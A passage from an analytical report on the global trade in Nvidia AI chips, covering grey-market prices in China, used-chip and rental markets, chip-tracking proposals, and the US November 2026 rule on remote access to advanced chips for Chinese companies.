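The multiples use a US price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April 2026, both reported by Benzinga, citing Reuters. The Financial Times put the usual US price at about $400,000, which would raise the June multiple from 2.0 to nearly 2.8. Its figure may be lower because the servers had different amounts of memory or other equipment.

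The most recent prices are the least certain. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300s had sold out and that buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. With no B300s in stock, $3 million is only an asking price, and few buyers may have paid it.

### What goes into a markup

A high markup usually indicates scarcity, but it also covers other costs, including tax. Ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong to the mainland carry 13% value-added tax, which would be about 1.2 million of the 10.3 million yuan in the September contract. In late 2025, the Chinese price was only about 14% above the American one. Tax alone could have explained nearly all of that difference, in which case B300s were then almost as easy to buy in Shenzhen as in California.

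Buyers also risk losing the goods. In September, servers for immediate delivery cost over 15 million yuan, while a buyer willing to wait a month or two paid about a third less. That is an unusually large discount for a short wait, particularly when prices were rising. It suggests that buyers seriously doubted whether the servers would arrive, because officials might seize them on the way or the seller might break the contract.

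The people who take the legal risk must also be paid, and they do most of their work outside China. 财经杂志 concludes that the large profits go to transit companies abroad, which get the servers from approved buyers. Small brokers get very little. Zhou was promised about $5,000 a server, or roughly 0.2% of the September price. By contrast, Taiwanese prosecutors allege a gain of about $287,000 a server in the Keelung case.

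The lack of a warranty, by contrast, makes the markup understate how much Chinese companies would pay for the same server with normal support, because buyers value a server less if its maker will not repair it.

A markup is very weak evidence of how many chips are being sold. The price can be high because few chips are getting through, or because supply is large but demand has grown faster. In mid-2025 resellers sold over $1 billion of chips in three months, and by the end of that year the premium on a B300 was small. In late 2026 the premium was enormous, but nobody has published a count of the servers sold.

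Rental prices for chips also don't always follow sale prices. In 2024 the Financial Times found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. In April 2026, when B300 servers cost 7 million yuan, they rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts. At that rent, an owner would need about three years to recover the purchase price, not counting electricity. Owners who had bought at 4 million yuan would need less than two.

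### How prices responded to the rules

The H20 ban of April 2025 removed a large legal supply. Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s since the chip's introduction in 2024. Grey-market sales grew quickly after the ban, and demand seemed to fall when the United States relaxed it in July. But China then restricted H20 imports itself. In September 2025 its internet regulator told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Reuters' *China firms barred from buying Nvidia chips* (2025). Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered. This evidence concerns sales more than prices, and it fits the idea that buyers turn to smugglers when they can no longer buy a chip legally.

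The B300 became 75% more expensive between late 2025 and the end of April 2026, even though the United States decided in December 2025 to allow H200 sales, which should have lowered prices. The most likely reason is that no legal chips had arrived. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. The B300 is also much more powerful than the H200, so even a good supply of H200s might not have satisfied B300 buyers.

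Enforcement probably caused much of the increase. Reuters' four sources said prices rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, and US prosecutors had announced the Super Micro charges in March. The sources also mentioned strong demand from Chinese technology companies. A worldwide shortage cannot explain much of the rise, because the US price rose only about 10% over the same months.

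The shortage soon spread to older hardware. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers using the A100, a chip released in 2020, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Buyers also began to adapt gaming cards for AI work. James attributes the price increase partly to Chinese customs officers holding up chips that the United States had approved, so Beijing's policy was raising grey-market prices as well as Washington's.

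The price of a B300 for later delivery rose by about 14% between early August and 8 September. Small legal deliveries of H200s in August did not reverse the trend, and were probably too few to affect the market for the B300, which is a better chip.

In November BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. B300 rents inside China then rose by nearly 10% in about two weeks, while US rents continued to fall. Outside China, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Rents would not have diverged so much if moving servers into China were quick and cheap. But the wider gap also gives owners of the unwanted B300s a stronger reason to sell to smugglers, and shipping and customs can take weeks, so any effect on Chinese prices may come later.

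### Repairs without Nvidia

Nvidia argues that a data centre built from smuggled servers is a bad investment because the company "does not provide any service or support for such systems", according to a statement quoted in the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $1 million problem is getting worse in China*. The lack of support is a handicap because parts fail regularly in a large cluster, and one faulty chip can interrupt work spread over thousands of others.

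But China has a repair trade that can replace some of this support. Gamers Nexus visited independent shops that salvage valuable components from the dead circuit boards of banned chips for reuse. Some modify cards by hand to give them more memory than any version Nvidia sells. One repairer routinely removed processors from their boards and prepared them to be soldered onto others. These shops would exist without the export controls, and Gamers Nexus does not regard them as part of a black market, but their parts can come from smugglers. The team also interviewed a Chinese citizen in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and sent the processors to Chinese companies, in breach of US export law.

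Repairing single cards is different from keeping thousands of chips working together. A shop can replace a memory chip, but it cannot honour a warranty or supply a part when it has no dead boards to take one from. The Guizhou data centre is better evidence that large installations can be kept working. Its co-founder said it was running at full capacity and that her main regret was not buying more servers when they were cheap. 财经杂志 does not explain who maintains the data centre or whether all its servers came through the grey market.

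## Used chips and spare capacity on the legal market

Outside China, most trade in used AI chips is ordinary business between companies with no connection to smuggling. This trade receives little oversight, even though it passes chips to owners the original seller never checked. Renting and lending add more parties, so different companies may own, house and use the same chip.

### Where used chips come from

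The big cloud companies are the largest sellers of used AI chips, according to Hashrate Index, a market-data site. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft installs Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it often puts its older A100s and H100s up for sale. Businesses that close AI projects add to the supply.

Many of these chips still work. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, an analysis by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, explains why an owner might replace them anyway. Many data centres cannot get more electricity, and newer chips do more work per watt. Eventually, the power an old chip uses would earn more running a new one. A company with spare power may still find the old chip worth buying.

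Failed cloud companies are another source. Many AI chips belong to "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting them out. Jeffrey Moerdler, a lawyer quoted by Bisnow, points out that neoclouds sign 15-year leases on data centres while their customers commit for between an hour and three years. If the customers leave, the neocloud still owes rent. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported in October 2026 that investors were worried about the debts these companies were taking on.

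Genesis Cloud, a Munich company with 24 employees, began renting out H100s in November 2023 and later appears to have closed. Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* relies on old blog posts to reconstruct its history. After a closure like this, the chips can pass to a liquidator, a lender or a leasing company, and no public register shows where they go next.

Leased servers also come back on the market when their leases end. The leasing company then has to find another user or a buyer, and it may know much less about the new customer than Nvidia knew about the original one.

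### Chips as loan collateral

Neoclouds seldom have enough cash to buy thousands of chips, so they borrow against the chips, which the lender can take if they fail to repay. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes that a new company needs both a lender and a committed customer before a data-centre operator will rent it space.

If an AI company defaults on a loan, control of its chips could pass to its lenders. In June 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI signed a $5 billion debt facility on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis. If xAI defaults, the lenders, including the investment firm Apollo, may take over Colossus and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). This was still hypothetical when McNulty wrote in May 2026.

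In such a default, the lenders would take control of the chips and rent them to new tenants, but the chips would stay in Memphis. A location check would find nothing unusual, even though different companies would be training models on them. McNulty doubts that the lenders know what they would be getting, because a cluster's value depends on its condition and on the staff who know how to run it. About 9% of modern data-centre chips fail each year.

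Nvidia wants much more lending of this kind. In August 2026 it announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, KKR and other financial firms to raise up to $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to 董's *黄仁勋5000亿豪赌的关键*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. Some of the firms intend to bundle chip leases into securities and sell them to insurers and other investors. Jensen Huang promised a 25% guarantee of the chips' residual value, their worth when the lease ends.

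Most lenders now demand full repayment within three to five years because they assume the chips will be worth almost nothing after that. A bank left with obsolete chips may find few buyers, whereas repossessed aircraft can be sold in an established second-hand market. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reported in October that banks and investors valued the chips lower than Nvidia did. If the plan goes ahead at close to full size, large numbers of chips could come off lease at around the same time near the end of the decade.

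### Brokers, lessors and rental marketplaces

Several kinds of company handle used chips. Asset-disposal firms such as HOBI collect, grade and resell retired equipment. Online exchanges match buyers with sellers. One of them, Compute Exchange, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s on 17 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). A buyer submits a request and the exchange finds a suitable supplier. Sellers also list individual cards on general auction sites.

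A company that only wants computing time can rent it from a large cloud provider, a neocloud or an online marketplace. *Cloud GPU Rental Live*, a price-comparison page, had 82 listings on 3 December 2026 from providers including Crusoe, Hyperstack, RunPod and Vast.ai. On Vast.ai, many separate owners rent out their own machines.

Customers who rent computing power can also resell it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports accounts of customers dividing up rented clusters and subletting the parts during the shortage of early 2026. In some of the largest deals, a big cloud company rents from a neocloud and resells the computing time to an AI developer. The neocloud's lenders prefer this because the big company is more likely to pay. Such resale is lawful, but the original rental contract names the reseller rather than the user.

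### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis publishes one of the longer price records. Its composite index combines the prices that cloud companies and marketplaces post with its own surveys, and gives more weight to the large clouds. The table also shows SemiAnalysis's separate price ranges for one-year contracts and for on-demand rental, which a customer can start and stop at will. The ranges exclude the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market.

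| Period | Composite index, per chip-hour | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | No figure | No figure | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | No figure | $2.65–3.30 |
| April–June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| October–December 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
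| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | No figure | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |
| Mid-November 2026 | $2.82 | No figure | No figure |

These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

Chip rents fell for two years after the shortage of 2023 because cloud companies installed chips faster than demand grew and undercut one another to keep them in use. The price of one-year contracts then rose 38%, from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although many people in the industry had expected rents to fall further once Blackwell chips became common.

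SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and use far more computing time than a chatbot. Supply also tightened as memory became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed their orders. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before about September. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a close view of the market but also benefits when people believe chips are scarce.

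Rental prices jumped a second time in late summer. The data firm Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An H200 cost $4.56 the same day, and a B200 $6.75. Companies that could not get enough new chips were renting old ones instead.

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. BIS's new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips had left some servers without their intended customers. Rents had fallen, but from a high level. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported on 22 November that H100 rents were still nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, and that some analysts thought tighter credit might be the reason. That would make sense if companies that could not borrow to buy new chips were renting old ones. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*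 published Silicon Data figures showing that B200 spot rents were 28% higher in November than in May.

These indices measure different things and can differ widely. SemiAnalysis' composite was almost the same in November 2026 as a year before, although 星島日報 reported a rise of nearly 60%. The composite also barely moved during the shortage in the spring. Cloud companies rarely change their posted prices, so when demand rises, their chips sell out before prices go up, if they go up at all. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a transaction index of $2.74 an hour with a median advertised price of $3.53.

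Posted prices also leave out most of the rental business, which consists of privately negotiated contracts for six months or longer. And an index doesn't show who is renting, so a regulator could see a sudden rise in demand without learning whether it came from a thousand small companies or one large one.

### What a used chip is worth

Prices for used chips are harder to find than rental rates. The available figures are mostly asking prices from companies that trade in the hardware or write for buyers.

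| Chip | Date | Price per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB of memory, used | 2025 | $8,000–12,000 | Introl |
| A100, 80 GB, used | 2025 | $12,000–18,000 | Introl |
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | July–September 2026 | About $7,800 | Laurent |
| A100, 40 GB, used, at auction | July–September 2026 | $2,000–4,000 | Laurent |
| H100 class, retired | 2026 | $15,000–20,000 | HOBI |

The 2025 figures are from Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, and the H100 range is from HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, warns that such prices depend on the card's condition and the seller. His auction range comes from a single Reddit comment.

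At these prices, the eight chips in an H100 server would cost $120,000 to $160,000, and eight refurbished A100s would cost about $62,000, not counting the rest of the machine. According to IntuitionLabs, new H100s have usually listed for between the high $20,000s and $40,000 each, so a used one costs very roughly half as much.

A used chip is worth what it can still earn, less the cost of running it. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and its owner finds customers for 80% of the year, or about 7,000 hours. It brings in $16,500. If electricity, space, staff and repairs cost $7,000, the owner keeps $9,500 a year. A buyer who wants a 15% annual return, and expects the chip to last three more years, can pay:

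9,500 ÷ 1.15 + 9,500 ÷ 1.15² + 9,500 ÷ 1.15³ ≈ $21,700

If the chip has two years left, the last term drops out and the value is $15,400. Most of HOBI's range lies between these two results. At the October 2025 rent of $1.70, the owner would keep $4,900 a year, and a chip with three years left would be worth $11,200. The 38% rise in rents almost doubled the chip's value because the running costs did not change.

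Kshirsagar's doubts about the used market rest on the same arithmetic. In December 2025, when H100s rented for $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35, he argued that rents had fallen almost to the cost of running the chips, which would mean both were worth very little. He also expected annual releases of better chips to push prices down further. Rents rose instead, and dealers' prices for H100s suggest that buyers expect a healthy margin. It is harder to judge his broader claim that the chips will not stay useful for the five or six years many owners assume in their accounts. The H100 went on sale only in 2022. The A100 dates from 2020 and still sells for thousands of dollars, though during a shortage.

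### The records that pass with a chip

A used chip comes with few records, and none of them has to reach a government.

- **Serial number.** Nvidia and the server maker can link it to the first sale, but they do not learn of later sales unless someone tells them. The H100 also contains a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to swap than a sticker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state.
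- **Warranty and support.** Whether these carry over to a new owner depends on the contract. A buyer who asks the maker for support reveals that the chip has changed hands, and one who relies on independent repairers does not.
- **Loan notices.** In the United States, a lender normally files a public notice of its claim on a borrower's property. The notice may cover "all assets" without listing a single chip.
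- **Customs filings.** These exist only if the chip crosses a border, and they describe one shipment, not the chip's history.

A company in Texas that sells 1,000 used H100s to one in Ohio does not have to report the sale to anyone, because the sale is not an export. There will be an invoice and a bank transfer, and the companies' tax returns will include the money but not the chips' serial numbers. Hao Global bought its chips from Lenovo in a domestic sale of this kind. A seller in another country generally does not have to tell BIS about a resale unless the resale needs a US licence.

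### The stock that is already out there

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that millions of AI chips already existed and that they knew of no central effort to track them. New chips could be built to report their location, but that would not help track existing ones. Once existing chips were found, their owners could have secure processors fitted to them, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. The processors and enclosures would take one to two years to develop and about another year to manufacture and install.

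Used chips are a concern because they make it cheaper to build a cluster without dealing with Nvidia or a large server maker. At HOBI's prices, 5,000 used H100s would cost $75 million to $100 million. They would need about 6 megawatts before cooling, below BIS's threshold for closer scrutiny. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a medium-sized holding that a developer could link with others over long distances to train a large model.

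Training methods are also improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. On that estimate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. An ageing cluster can therefore train more capable models than it could when it was new, even though it falls further behind the best clusters.

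Kshirsagar notes that a buyer of used chips also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and that most companies with these are already in the business. A newcomer can rent a data centre and hire engineers, but that is expensive and means other people will know about the operation.

Scher and Thiergart suggested that the United States start early and add stronger monitoring to its export controls, for example by closely tracking the resale of H100s throughout 2025. They also proposed tax incentives for universities, start-ups and other small owners to keep their chips in large data centres, so that inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. The United States did not set up a scheme to track resales in 2025. A chip registry, which would extend tracking to every transfer, is still only a proposal.

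Cost is one objection. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing every chip's paperwork is not feasible, and tracking single cards on auction sites would take a lot of effort and cover very little computing power. A rule that covered only sales of, say, 500 chips or more would be much cheaper to run. Sellers could split large orders to avoid it, so the threshold would have to apply to total sales to the same buyer over time.

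Businesses also have reason to keep sales private, because a record of who buys chips and how many would reveal companies' plans to anyone who obtained it. Cloud companies might accept a confidential report to BIS more readily than inspectors in their buildings. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect such inspections to be politically difficult.

The most serious doubt is whether the reports would achieve much. Smugglers would not file them, or would name a false buyer. Hao Global, for example, would probably not have reported its sales to Shenzhen. A missing report would be useful only if someone later asked the last registered owner to show the chips. Reports would also miss any change of user through a rental, a sublet or a lender's takeover, because they record only sales by the owner. The H100 is also a shrinking part of the problem, because each year's sales of more powerful chips reduce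 its share of the world's computing power.

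## Chinese companies renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without importing any of them. An operator in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan buys the servers and installs them in its data centre. Engineers in Shanghai then log in remotely, upload their code and data, and download a trained model. The chips never enter a country where US rules forbid them. Until November 2026, export-control lawyers generally regarded such rentals as legal, provided the operator was not Chinese-owned. Alibaba rented capacity this way from Megaspeed, a cloud company that bought billions of dollars of chips.

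### From California to Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal traced one set of chips from Nvidia to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) summarises the investigation. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers. An Indonesian telecoms company then acquired 32 racks of those servers, ran them in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech. Nvidia's GB200 racks hold 72 chips each, so 32 racks contain 2,304.

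Nvidia's sale to Aivres was domestic. Aivres's sale to the telecoms company was an export, but exports to Indonesia did not then require a licence, and the buyer was not Chinese. INF Tech bought only a service. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked*.

An end-use check like those in the Super Micro case would have found nothing wrong in Jakarta, because all 32 racks would have been there, switched on, with the right serial numbers. The evidence of a Chinese user was in the rental contract and the operator's login records, which BIS does not routinely see.

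For a Chinese start-up, renting abroad also has advantages over buying from a broker in Shenzhen. The foreign operator can get support from the server's maker, and the start-up does not risk a deposit on a machine that may never arrive. In September 2026 a B300 server ordered in China cost nearly three times the American price, while a start-up renting in Jakarta could pay closer to world rates. But the start-up depends on the foreign operator, which may end the contract if it fears losing its own supply of chips.

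Some Chinese companies have rented chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole*, relaying an older report in The Information, describes ByteDance renting Nvidia chips from the American cloud company Oracle. The deal involved no exports, so the export rules had even less bearing on it than on the Jakarta case.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

On 25 November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. The companies are RiCloud AI and Aivres, the server maker in the INF Tech case. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) reports that some of the chips were then leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia, and that the US government has not accused either firm of wrongdoing.

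RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation. It later became a preferred partner, which brings priority access to Nvidia's most advanced chips. CBS also found that Yuxing's chief executive had a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. The degree is weak evidence of how the company uses its servers, but a seller would normally want to ask about it.

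One of RiCloud's contracts looks odd. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers, containing 2,400 chips, for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The lease works out at $400,000 a server, which the Financial Times gives as the usual American purchase price. There may be an ordinary explanation, since a company without a record in computing might be unable to get an allocation from Nvidia or a loan to buy the servers. But BIS tells exporters to look carefully at customers with no history of buying such chips, and the lease also raises the question of who will use the servers.

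Aivres, a much larger business, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the United States blacklisted in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist, and Nvidia lists it as an "elite" partner, its highest tier. Faisal reports a New York Times analysis of trade records which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. At $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $3 billion would buy around 48,000 chips. Some of these exports may also be counted in the Megaspeed figures, because Inspur's US subsidiary was an important early supplier to Megaspeed.

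A Chinese-owned firm can buy chips in San Jose because the sale is not an export. BIS guidance from May 2026 applied the headquarters rule to "all destinations outside the United States". RiCloud could therefore run its servers in California without a licence, but would need one to send them to its own data centre in Malaysia. Before November 2026, it could have sold them to an unrelated Malaysian company without a licence. The guidance does not mention leases, which share features of both cases because the Malaysian company would use the servers while a Chinese-owned firm still owned them.

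On 4 December, CBS News followed up with *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), a report about a company in Southeast Asia that Nvidia has called a core strategic partner. According to the report, the Chinese government owns part of the company, which works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. As with the Californian firms, these are a news organisation's findings and not criminal charges.

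### Why lawyers considered rental lawful

The legal distinction between shipping a chip and renting it out dates to January 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to its export regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that BIS understood an export as the transfer of something, such as hardware or downloadable software code, whereas a customer who runs a job on somebody else's computer receives only the results.

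The Biden administration tried to narrow the gap with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. A former Commerce official told the Journal that the rule would have let the government scrutinise the chips' buyers as well as the exporter. The Trump administration decided not to enforce it. The former official, quoted by PC Gamer, said that as a result the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence".

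BIS took a stricter view of past rentals in the rule it issued in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, reports that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely.

The government could use the headquarters rule against some rentals, because the rule covers chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. Suppose an operator orders 32 racks only after a customer in Shanghai has agreed to rent all of them. A prosecutor could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start, regardless of who owned them. The argument would be much weaker against an operator with hundreds of customers, a few of them Chinese.

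Operators have a good answer, because BIS twice told companies that its regulations did not cover remote computing. The new rule also gives existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, which suggests that they were not already illegal. The May 2026 guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) notes that these included chips that might have arrived without a valid licence. However, the guidance is not an amnesty, and it directs companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations.

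### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department skipped the usual period of public comment beforehand by issuing an interim final rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

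The rule controls the supply of chips and does not treat logging in to a server as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will be used in a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule, such as Chinese firms and their foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP at a single data centre or at several linked ones.

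The requirement applies worldwide, to data centres in Germany and Japan as well as Malaysia. It also applies to chips built into foreign-made equipment. US export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the other export rules, and BIS expects data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The next section, "Identity checks for cloud customers and resellers", describes how a provider can do this.

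A data centre may need a licence if its customers change long after it bought its chips. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks. Two years later the banks leave, and a Chinese AI developer offers to rent 1,000 of the chips. The cloud company now needs a licence, although no chips have been moved or sold, because the rule covers changes of use. This applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule is one of the few US requirements that apply when a used chip gets a new user as well as when it gets a new owner.

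Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they want to buy newer chips, but less of one if they already have all the hardware they need. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, and BIS controls how quickly it processes applications. A separate 30-day exemption, with conditions, covers goods that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

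The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what a customer sees. BIS explains that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat" as training advanced models. The exception matters most for large internet companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also needs computing power for other kinds of AI. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so a provider that relies on the exception has to trust the customer's description of its work or find a way to check it.

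The rule also makes it harder for companies in restricted countries to have their own AI chips made abroad. Chip foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier licence requirements for the several dozen countries covered since 2023.

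### How much computing power falls below the threshold

A Chinese customer can rent about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800) or about 333 B200s (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000) without triggering the licence requirement.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 | 42 |

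These are small numbers for the industry. Ninety-five H100 servers draw just under a megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS tells exporters to look more closely at a data centre. The 760 H100s in those servers would cost about $16 million a year to rent at the March 2026 one-year contract price of $2.35 per chip per hour. If each of INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips matches a B200, their combined TPP is about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. If the rule had been in force, the Indonesian operator's supplier would have needed a licence as soon as it knew about INF Tech.

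Only the computing power supplied to restricted customers counts towards the threshold, not the data centre's total. It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to computing power for "companies", while Wiley Rein refers to "an entity". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies would need a licence if the customers are counted together, but not if they are counted separately. BIS's own summary uses the plural, which favours the stricter reading.

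TPP measures chips' speed, so the length of a rental doesn't affect the total. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 750 for three years stays below it despite getting about 500 times as much computing.

### Splitting demand among providers

The more serious weakness is that a Chinese company can rent from several providers. It could rent 10,000 H100s from 14 providers without taking more than 759 from any of them. If the providers' data centres are not linked, no provider needs a licence for this customer unless that provider's other Chinese customers take it over the limit. Each provider sees only its own contract, and the rule does not require providers to share information with each other.

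BIS anticipated part of this problem by counting linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count as linked if a network lets them pool their capacity, share work and hold copies of the same data, so that they operate "as a unified whole". An operator with 700 H100s in Johor and 700 in Jakarta could exceed the threshold if it runs the two sites as one system. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest.

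The definition fits less well when the customer links the sites. If a developer rents from 14 unrelated providers and connects the machines itself to train one model, the 14 sites share a workload, which arguably makes them linked. But the providers may not know about one another, and the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how sites are added up as important subjects for public comments.

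Splitting helps some kinds of work more than others. Chips that train one large model have to exchange data constantly, so spreading them among 14 companies' data centres makes training slower and harder to manage, though Scher and Thiergart think a model could be trained across sites of about 5,000 chips each. Answering users' questions is much easier to divide, because a few servers can handle each request without contacting any others. Small experiments and generating text to train a later model are also easier to divide. The threshold is therefore a greater obstacle to training the largest models than to most other uses.

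A customer that splits its rentals among several providers must negotiate more contracts, probably at worse prices than for one large cluster, and each additional provider might become suspicious or report the customer to BIS. The customer could reduce that risk by renting through resellers or newly formed companies. Detection would then depend on the quality of identity checks rather than the size of the threshold.

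A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If they kept improving at the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that needed 7,000 H100s one year would need about 780 two years later, which is close to the limit. BIS could lower the threshold to compensate, but more ordinary businesses would then need licences.

### Licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule covers shipping chips, not renting them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

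Chips going to a company are exempt if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly. The exemption depends on the recipient's nationality, not the seller's, so an American cloud company can receive servers at its own Johor site without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. If the American company rented more than 760 H100s' worth of capacity to Chinese customers, its suppliers would still have to consider the worldwide rule.

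Under the new requirement, Aivres would have needed a licence to ship to an Indonesian telecoms company in the INF Tech arrangement, even if it knew nothing about the tenant in Shanghai. Hao Global's second order, supposedly for Thailand, and Earthmade's alleged shipments to Malaysia and Singapore would have needed licences too. The requirement would not have stopped Hao Global's first order, which the company presented as a domestic purchase.

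### Objections and early effects

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries, the cost of compliance and the government's capacity to enforce the rule.

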